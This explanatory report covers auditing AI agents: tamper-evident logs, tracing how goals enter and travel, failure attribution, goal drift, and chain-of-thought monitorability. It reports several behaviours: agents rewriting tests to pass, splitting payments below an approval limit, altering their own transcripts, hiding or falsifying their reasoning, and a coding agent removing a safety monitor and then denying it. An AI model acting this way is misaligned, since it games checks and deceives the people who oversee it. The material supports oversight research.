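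Suppose the agent disables a line in a test file and declares that it is testing a hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis is supposed to be read-only, but a file has changed, so the harness logs a contradiction. It logs only a warning if a command looks suspicious, such as a supposedly read-only command that contains a delete instruction. It also flags any change to a protected file, whatever the model declared. An optional guardrail mode blocks suspicious read-only commands before they run.

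Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating and should instead report the faulty test. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on 206 tasks each. Agents cheated in 49 of the 400 runs that finished, changing the tests in 16 and tailoring the code to them in 33. Two people read the agents' declared reasons and judged that these disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs, or 90% (95% confidence interval 78–96%). One agent, for example, declared that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests.

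The automatic check contributed much less. It found contradictions in only three runs, and the declared reasons had already disclosed the cheating in all three. One cause is that the models declared types only for shell commands. When they used a file-editing tool, the harness assigned the type, so there was no claim to contradict. In all 33 runs with tailored code, the models made their changes with a file-editing tool.

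In the five runs that escaped, the reasons were vague or described only the problem. One agent edited a test and gave as its reason that the test's expected value was incorrect, without saying that it was changing the test. The stated reason may well have been true, since the benchmark's tests are wrong by design.

A reason declared before the command runs cannot be an excuse the model invented after seeing the result. If the reason describes the cheat, it is good evidence that the model had the information that made the act a cheat. It is weaker evidence of why the model acted, because models can give reasons that did not cause their actions. If the declared type contradicts the command, the declaration was false, but the model may have chosen the wrong label by mistake.

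The 90% figure may not carry over to agents that have a reason to conceal their cheating. The harness did not act on its findings during these runs, so the models had little to gain from concealment. Disclosure also varied by model, from 78% of Qwen's cheating runs to 97% of Mistral's. Bobadilla and colleagues did not run the same models without the requirement, so it is unclear how much of the disclosure would have appeared in an ordinary transcript.

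EPISTEME blocked network access, so every lasting effect of a command was a change to files that the harness could inspect. A payment, by contrast, takes effect at a bank, so checking a declaration about it requires the bank's records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses logs kept by both the company that runs an agent and the companies whose tools it uses. The agent company's logs may reveal more about how a tool affected the agent, while the tool companies' logs may reveal more about what the tool did in the world.

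### Protecting the record

An agent that can write to its own log can change the evidence about itself, so EPISTEME keeps its journal outside the agent's sandbox. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered parts of their own transcripts. The observations in the log must also come from a source the agent does not control. If the agent can interfere with the software that reports what its tools did, the log can contain false entries even when it is stored on another machine.

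The company that runs the agent may also have reasons to edit the log. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same string. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system that keeps its log away from the agent's machine, computes the hash of entry i roughly as

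h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1), i, contents of entry i )

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the chain. A simpler version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the sequence number i. In both, a verifier recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is valid. To make such changes detectable, the company has to regularly store the latest hash somewhere it cannot overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain, but a timestamping service or a public log could also work. If the company runs the outside log itself, everyone else still has to trust the company. Only the hash leaves the company,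 so the contents of the original log can stay private.

Nian and colleagues grade log protection from level 0 (none), through append-only and hash-chained logs, to level 3, where digital signatures let outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system. According to Wang and colleagues, the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed do not establish protection against later tampering. A log without established protection is adequate for a company debugging its own agent, but not for an outsider who has to rely on the company's log. None of these protections makes an entry true, because a hash chain also preserves false declarations.

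### Cost, privacy and retention

A log can preserve the exact context of every call without storing the same text repeatedly. If the software resends the whole history each time, an agent that makes 200 calls while its context grows steadily to 300,000 tokens will send about 30 million tokens in total, most of them repeated. A log that stores each new piece of text once, along with a list of the pieces used in each call, needs only about 300,000 tokens plus the lists.

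Privacy is a harder problem. The full context of a purchasing agent may contain bank details, passwords and private correspondence. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about the agents may also reveal information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse. They suggest recording more detail for riskier activities and restricting access, for example by requiring investigators to justify each request for particular records.

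Some business customers want no logs at all. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. A 72-hour limit would have erased the record of where the purchasing agent's three-week-old note came from. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory.

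As a partial compromise, *aiAuthZ* encrypts sensitive content and erases it when the retention period ends, but keeps the entry itself. The chain remains verifiable because the hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, not the encrypted text. The company can still prove that the agent requested a payment and that the system allowed it. However, the wording of the note and the planner's context are lost, and these are the most useful evidence for an audit of intentions because they distinguish evasion from habit. It would make sense to keep full content for longer when a run moves money or comes near an approval limit, and to suspend deletion as soon as someone reports an incident.

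### A record of the split invoice

The invented record below covers payment of the $8,400 invoice. Each entry would also include a run number, the parent run and the hash of the previous entry.

| Time | Component | Contents of the entry | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Memory store | Loads note 41, version 2: "large invoices stall; pay in parts". Run 2764 wrote it three weeks earlier. | An inherited habit requires this entry. If the run had not loaded the note, evasion and misreading would remain. |
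| 10:02:12 | Planner, first call | Full context, including the invoice, the note and the $5,000 approval rule | Evasion requires the planner to have known about approval. If the rule were absent here and later, habit and misreading would be more likely. |
| 10:02:19 | Document tool | Returns the supplier's terms, which mention instalments | A misreading requires the planner to have seen the terms before it chose the amounts. |
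| 10:02:31 | Planner, second call | Full context; encrypted reasoning; the message "follow the usual procedure"; two tasks of $4,200 for the executor | The reasoning might separate all three explanations if the provider opened it. The message fits any of them. |
| 10:02:34 | Executor | Context with one payment and no invoice total; declared reason: "pay the supplier the amount due" | If there was evasion, it probably came from the planner. The declared reason does not help to choose between the explanations. |
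| 10:02:36 and 10:02:47 | Bank | Two transfers of $4,200 to the same supplier, with no approval request | These confirm the split. The eleven-second gap counts slightly against a belief that the two parts were due on different dates. |

The order of the entries matters as much as their contents. If the planner had opened the supplier's terms only after the second transfer, the terms could not have caused the split. The full context of the second call also matters, because the approval rule might have been in the first call but dropped out before the planner chose the amounts. An auditor who checked only the company's current settings would find the rule and wrongly assume that the planner had it.

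The values in the table are consistent with all three explanations. The auditor could ask the provider to open the reasoning from the second call. The first entry also identifies the run that wrote the note, so if the company has kept that run's record, the auditor can find out what "stall" referred to.

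## Tracing where a goal entered and how it travelled

The log of the split invoice shows that run 2764 wrote note 41, so an auditor can trace the advice to "pay in parts" back to before the payment. The auditor first needs a list of the places a goal can come from, because some of them leave nothing in a log.

### Where a goal can come from

| Origin | How it could lead to split invoices | What the record would show |
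|---|---|---|
| Training | The model tends to work around whatever delays a task | Nothing, because the tendency is in the model's weights |
| System prompt | Standing instructions tell the agent to pay suppliers the same day | Text at the start of every call |
| User request | An employee wants the invoice cleared before noon | The employee's message |
| Memory | A note recommends paying in parts | A read of the memory store, and a write in some earlier run |
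| Tool output | A supplier's email asks for two payments | The result of a tool call |
| Another agent | The planner tells the executor to make two payments | A message between agents |
| The agent's own planning | The agent decides that paying on time requires avoiding the approval queue | Reasoning, if anyone can read it |

Training includes two influences that an auditor cannot separate using a log. A model first learns to predict text by people with every kind of goal, and developers then train it to complete tasks and give answers that people like. The agent's own planning is not a fully independent origin of goals. An agent that decides to avoid the approval queue must already have some aim that the queue obstructs, so an auditor who finds this decision in the reasoning should keep looking for that aim.

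The same goal can also lead to different actions when the agent's beliefs change. If the purchasing agent came to believe that each instalment was a separate invoice, it could split every large bill while still following the approval rule as it understood it.

Some goals form while an agent is running, rather than arriving as text or ready-made from training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes feedback loops in which an agent's output changes the world and the result becomes its next input. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, they became both more engaging and more toxic, even when the prompt told it to avoid toxicity. In simulated tool-use tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. A purchasing agent that kept retrying a blocked payment in different forms might likewise end up splitting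 it, although no text had recommended this.

An agent may also seem to acquire a goal when it has only lost a constraint. If compaction removed the approval rule, no text would have introduced the aim of avoiding approval, so the auditor should look for the last call that still contained the rule.

### Working backwards from the act

An auditor can draw the record as a graph whose nodes are texts (such as prompts, notes and tool results) and acts (such as model calls and payments). An arrow runs from a text to each act that read it, and from an act to each text it wrote. Every version of a text needs its own node, since otherwise an edit made to a note after a payment would look like one of the payment's inputs. Separate nodes for each version also ensure that all the arrows point forward in time.

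The auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Start from the act in question. Starting from a suspicious text is less reliable, because most texts in a long run lead to most of the later acts.
2. Write down the aim to look for, keeping the practice (paying in parts) separate from the purpose (avoiding approval).
3. List the texts that the act read, find the acts that wrote those texts, and repeat. Continue across runs and agents until the trail reaches a person, an outside document or the model itself.
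4. Mark the first node where the practice appears, the first where the purpose appears, and any node where the wording changes.
5. Mark every node that could have stopped the aim, and note whether it had the information to do so.
6. Mark the gaps, such as encrypted reasoning or a note with no recorded author.

For the fifth step, *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), suggests useful places to look. Software can label incoming text with its source and check its integrity. At the planner, it can record which inputs a belief came from and quarantine anything derived from a bad input. It can also check permissions before the agent acts. Shi and colleagues find that existing defences concentrate on what agents believe and plan, and neglect these permission checks.

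If a link is missing, the auditor may be able to restore it by matching wording, as METR's investigators did when they searched transcripts for the actions that posted particular messages. More often the graph has too many links. In a loop that resends the whole history, each call reads the output of every earlier call, so a run of 200 calls has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links between calls. The graph therefore rules out few possible sources of a goal within such a run. It rules out more between runs or agents, because only some of the text is passed on.

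### The split invoice, traced back

Suppose the company kept the record of run 2764. Three weeks before the split invoice, the agent tried to pay a different supplier $7,600 in one payment, and the payment tool returned "held for approval". Four days later the supplier emailed to complain and said that other customers paid in parts. The planner wrote "Approval is holding this up. Two payments would go through today", and the agent cancelled the first payment and made two of $3,800. It then saved a note, which it shortened before the run ended.

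Working backwards from the two transfers of $4,200, the auditor would find:

| Node | What it contains | Could it have stopped the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Two payments to one supplier, eleven seconds apart | Yes, if it had added up payments to the same supplier |
| Executor | One payment at a time | Not with the information it had |
| Planner, second call | The invoice, the note and the supplier's terms | Yes, if the approval rule was still in its context |
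| Note 41, version 2 | "large invoices stall; pay in parts" | Yes, if the software had held back notes about how to pay until someone reviewed them |
| Note 41, version 1 (run 2764) | "invoices over $5,000 stall at approval; pay in parts" | Yes, and a reviewer would have seen the problem more easily here |
| Planner's message (run 2764) | "Approval is holding this up. Two payments would go through today" | Yes. The purpose of avoiding approval first appears here |
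| Supplier's email (run 2764) | A remark that other customers pay in parts | Only if the software had kept suppliers' suggestions from influencing payments. The practice first appears here |

The practice therefore came from a supplier, and the purpose came from the agent's own planning in run 2764. No employee asked for either. The evasion explanation is now strong for the payments in run 2764. For the $8,400 invoice, the auditor has learned that the planner read a note that no longer gave a reason after the agent shortened it. All three explanations still fit that payment. Evasion remains possible because the planner could have combined "stall" with the approval rule and worked out the reason again.

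The company can also follow the arrows forward from note 41 to find every later run that loaded it, then check the payments made in those runs.

### Available text is not always a cause

An arrow from the note to the planner shows that the planner read the note, but not that the note changed the planner's decision. The approval rule, the invoice and the supplier's terms also have arrows to the same call, and the graph doesn't show which of these inputs influenced the decision.

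In *Sell Me This Stock*, researchers fed manipulated data through the tools of agents that recommend stocks. All eight models tested then made recommendations that did not match the client's risk tolerance, in 65% to 99% of turns. A graph of a long session would show paths to these recommendations from the false data in earlier turns as well as in the current one. But 95% of the unsuitable recommendations still occurred when the researchers contaminated only the current turn, so the agents' memory of earlier turns, though available, was not the main cause.

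Copied details are better evidence that an agent used a source than the fact that the source was available to it. In the same experiment, 80% of the risk scores that agents cited matched the manipulated value exactly, so it is hard to doubt that the agents had used the tool's output. A match on "pay in parts" would prove little because the phrase is so ordinary.

If the record is complete and the graph has no path from the note to the payments, the note cannot have caused them. The presence of a path is less decisive, so the graph is best at ruling out origins. Reruns can test those that remain.

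### How accurately people and programs find the responsible step

The closest measurements of how well this kind of tracing works come from failure attribution, in which a person or program reads the log of a failed task and identifies the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required web browsing, files and other tools. Each failure is attributed to the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. Three experts labelled the logs by judging what a correction would have changed. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

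The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The figures below are averages over two types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
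| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method achieved both 53.5% accuracy at naming the agent and 14.2% at naming the step, although the paper's abstract attributes both figures to "the best method". Reading the whole log was the best method for naming the agent but was worse than guessing for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent can act many times in one log, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

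Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods almost never found the exact step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. They did better in aggregate, and all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors across the logs from one hand-built system. An auditor could use these methods to find a company's least reliable component, but should not rely on them to identify the cause of a single incident.

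Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the cases could not be reliably attributed for this reason. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 new failures with complete inputs, and used an analysis agent to search the traces. With outputs alone, the agent named the correct agent in 54% of cases and the correct step in 17%. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Letting the analysis agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33%, but this fell to about 28% without the correct answer to the task, which may have no equivalent in a real incident.

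The experts who labelled TraceElephant did not always agree either. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues move the blame to a later component if it was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner's message in run 2764 could be to blame for the split invoice, while under Chen and colleagues' rule the payment tool would be to blame if its job included detecting split payments. The auditor therefore has good reason to mark both the first appearance of an aim and every missed chance to stop it, instead of blaming only one component.

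Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy with a newer program, but mostly on artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, they trained a small statistical model to compare the steps of a log by their words and word fragments. It found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 failures that researchers had created by inserting errors. On natural failures, it found the exact step in 27% of those in TraceElephant and 37% of those in a subset of Who&When, though the correct step was among its top three choices for 78% of that subset.

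The 91% is a poor guide to real incidents. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, the model still found 87% of the inserted errors, so it may have partly learned what an inserted error looks like. On agent software not seen in training, it found the correct step in 49.0% of logs, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the last step. Duan and colleagues compared it with other trained programs and three older open-weight language models, so current frontier models might do better on the natural failures. Going by these results, a single guess at the exact step of a natural failure is right roughly a third of the time or less.

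Tracing a goal may be harder still. These benchmarks all start from a failed task, whereas the purchasing agent succeeded in paying the supplier. Their labels mark mistakes rather than goals. Each log also covers a single run, so a program that read only the log of the $8,400 payment could not have found the message in run 2764.

### Goals that drift or pass to another agent

An agent's goal can also shift gradually, without any one step at which a new goal enters. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news articles argued for the opposite goal but never directly ordered a change. The main drift score compares how the agent spent its budget with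 what it did when nobody put pressure on it:

drift = share spent on the assigned goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure

If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score would be 0.2. Four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their assigned goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful system prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, significantly reduced the drift.

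In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, but it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already held. Models generally drifted more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions.

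Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because they were too far from their original instructions. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. This suggests the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

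If agents imitate what is in their context, one agent's drift could pass to another that takes over its work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulated fund with newer models. They scored the portfolio at each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

When the whole budget is invested, this score is the unsuitable share of the portfolio, so a portfolio that is 70% suitable scores 0.3. When the newer models ran the task from the beginning under pressure, they all scored close to zero for 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the context of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and let it continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning models resisted better, but only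 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. All ten runs of each model continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another starting point might have produced different results.

In this experiment, the inherited context included the earlier agent's actions as well as the messages that had led it away from its original goal. An auditor who searches only for a sentence stating the new goal could therefore miss how the goal travelled. If the purchasing agent's context had contained twenty earlier split payments, it might have split the next invoice even without note 41. The auditor should mark both the first act that fits the pattern and the first text that describes it.

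An agent can appear to have inherited its predecessor's goal because it has inherited the results of its predecessor's actions. After taking over from an agent that had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, most models put new money into the correct stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. In another takeover test, GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt did not explicitly state that requirement, but consistently kept to its goal when it did. Some of the drift therefore came from an unclear instruction, and an auditor should distinguish what the new agent chose from what it left in place.

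An agent's goal may not be in its current system prompt either. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B had been better than most models at following the system prompt over a contradictory user message, so a test of that ability would not have predicted the failure.

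Inheritance also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from a drifted agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations per experiment and did not test the explanation. An auditor who suspects the purchasing agent inherited its aim would have to test this with invoices and payment tools, because neither simulation shows how readily such an aim passes between payment runs.

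## Reading what the agent wrote about its reasons

The auditor can trace the split invoice back to a planner whose reasoning the company holds only in encrypted form. If the provider agreed to decrypt it, the auditor would have text that the planner wrote seconds before the payments, and would have to decide how far to believe it.

### Why the text is worth reading

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. When a model needs written reasoning to solve a problem, that reasoning has to contain some of the computation behind the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that overseers could read this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity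 might be fragile.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues tested monitors that read the reasoning of agents that write code. Some of the agents reward hacked, meaning they earned a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Monitors that read the reasoning caught more reward hacking than monitors that saw only the actions and outputs, according to Fu, Li and colleagues in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026).

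The argument from necessity applies only to steps that are hard for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Astra had to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything other than the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. But when a task required written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text.

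Splitting $8,400 into two amounts below $5,000 is closer to the trivia question, because a planner could do it without writing anything down, whatever its reason.

### How a reason can be missing

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (a different group from the one behind TraceElephant) gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of saying they had followed the hints.

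These percentages depend on a strict test, which requires the explanation to mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava objected in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness. A planner could likewise follow note 41 step by step and never cite it. Judging what counts as a mention is also partly subjective, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) acknowledges. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

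Training can make omissions more common. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Baker and colleagues found that this kind of training can teach models to conceal their reward hacking. The loan summaries that avoided mentioning nationality are a similar case.

Reasoning can also become too short or too bland to interpret. In a test that required GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters, the model replaced prose with an almost purely symbolic calculation. A reader could check the arithmetic but learn little else. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not treat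 the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what shaped the answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unfaithful reasoning can still help with monitoring, because text that explains an answer badly may contain a clue that a monitor can use.

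Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in December 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as mathematics that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
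- Outcome-property tests use some property of the result that the researchers can establish independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

Each test can give the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. The main score combines the share of real cases the monitor flags with the share of innocent ones it doesn't, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. According to the Russian business site Инк, OpenAI's earlier work found that a smaller model that reasoned at length could sometimes match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

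Intervention tests are the closest to an audit of the purchasing agent, because they measure whether a monitor can detect the influence of something like note 41. Fu and colleagues show why scores on these tests need careful interpretation. Suppose the agent splits 80 of 100 large invoices with the note, and only 20 of the same 100 without it. The note then caused at least 60 of the 80 splits. Suppose also that the monitor finds the note's influence in the reasoning behind 48 of the 80. If all 48 are among the 60 that the note caused, the monitor caught 80% of those 60. But if 20 of the 48 would have happened anyway, it caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%.

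In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the behaviour with and without the change, and let d be the share of cases with the change and the behaviour that the monitor flags. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

max(0, (d + R − 1) / R) ≤ share of caused cases detected ≤ min(1, d / R)

The usual score takes the upper limit, 80% in the example, so it may overstate how well the monitor performs. If the agent never split invoices without the note, R would be 1 and both limits would equal d. The choice of limit can change the conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe what influenced its answers, its score on one set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points using the lower one. Most of their training runs improved both scores.

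### Monitorability in late 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. Thirteen models followed such instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. These low rates offer some reassurance, because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request would probably struggle to disguise it.

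Astra's results made this out of date six months later. OpenAI found that Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests where researchers told models to avoid detection, recent models evaded monitors more often than earlier ones.

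Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra writing less, or sometimes nothing. In several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from both models. The gap remained in a test about destructive actions and in one about patients' opinions in health questions. In the health test, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to support them independently. A plausible false reason is harder for an auditor to notice than empty reasoning.

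Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they suggest that an agent can now make far more of its ordinary decisions without writing anything. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

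The causes are less clear. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models did more without written reasoning when their initial training made them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models could make reasoning more controllable. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

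A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can compute more without writing more. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design, and that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) treats Astra's design as speculation and reports tests of looping on small open models. The researchers doubled the number of loops in one model from four to eight and told it not to reveal a hint. Its monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%, but five of the eight kinds of task showed no such decline. They found no evidence that looped models were less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

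A model that writes less reasoning is not always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, which drafts and refines many words at once, wrote less than its conventional counterpart but was about as easy to monitor. High controllability also doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested twelve models and found that the link between controllability and monitorability varied with the task. An auditor therefore needs results for the particular model that ran the planner, preferably on similar work.

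### When the reasoning is spread over several texts

These tests give a monitor one model's work on one task. In the purchasing agent, the executor received neither the plan nor note 41, so its reasoning could be complete and accurate without mentioning approval.

Text that passes between components has to include what the next component needs. To make a payment, the executor needs a supplier and an amount, but not the reason there are two payments. Reasons are therefore more likely than instructions to be lost when one component passes work to another.

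Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent told another never to disable a safety monitor. When the second agent delegated the job to a sub-agent, it wrote only that monitoring should apply "as appropriate", and it and the sub-agent both read this as permission to leave the monitor out. The second agent then reported the work finished without mentioning the monitor, and when the user asked directly, it denied having removed it. Someone reading only the sub-agent's trace would see a reasonable interpretation of a loose instruction, and someone reading only the final report would see nothing wrong. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

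The intended reader also affects what a model writes. *Lie to Me* compared models' reasoning with the answers they gave to users. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint 93.0% of the time in its reasoning and 0.0% of the time in its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These percentages are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too large for that to explain. An answer can also reveal more than the reasoning does. In the test with patients' opinions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, although the opinion's influence was hard to detect in Astra's reasoning.

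The purchasing agent's record contains several kinds of text with different readers:

| Text | Written for | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's chain of thought | The planner itself | Steps too easy to need writing down, and anything that training discouraged |
| "follow the usual procedure" | The executor | The reason for two payments |
| Note 41, version 2 | Later runs | The approval limit, which version 1 mentioned |
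| A final report | An employee | Details that seem routine or unwelcome |
| A summary of the reasoning | The provider's customers | Whatever the summarising model considered minor |

A note can reveal more than the reasoning when a later run needs the information to act. Later runs could tell from the approval limit in version 1 of note 41 which invoices would stall. The agent could have dropped the limit from version 2 for brevity without hiding anything.

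### Rules for reading

1. Prefer what the agent wrote before the act. A later account can be an excuse, and the agent may no longer have the relevant context. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated in some runs. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

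2. Check each statement against what the agent then did. In a set of AISI's simulated security tasks, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every run and still often went beyond them. Mistakes in the other direction are possible too. Monitors wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning because it described shortcuts that the model had tried and then undone. Thinking about a forbidden act shows that the agent had the idea, but not that it went ahead.

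3. Judge the actions once before reading the reasoning. In a simulation that Exame describes, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, and reasoning has helped monitors in many other tests. Still, a persuasive justification can evidently do harm, a risk that Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, also describes. An auditor who writes down a first judgement can later see whether the reasoning added a fact or only a more comfortable description.

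4. Give more weight to an admission than to an innocent reason. Training tends to discourage text that looks like misconduct, so a model has little to gain by inventing it. The auditor should still check for role-play and for beliefs about the setting. Astra sometimes considered the possibility that its environment was simulated, and an agent that believes no money will move does not have the same intention as one that expects to pay a supplier.

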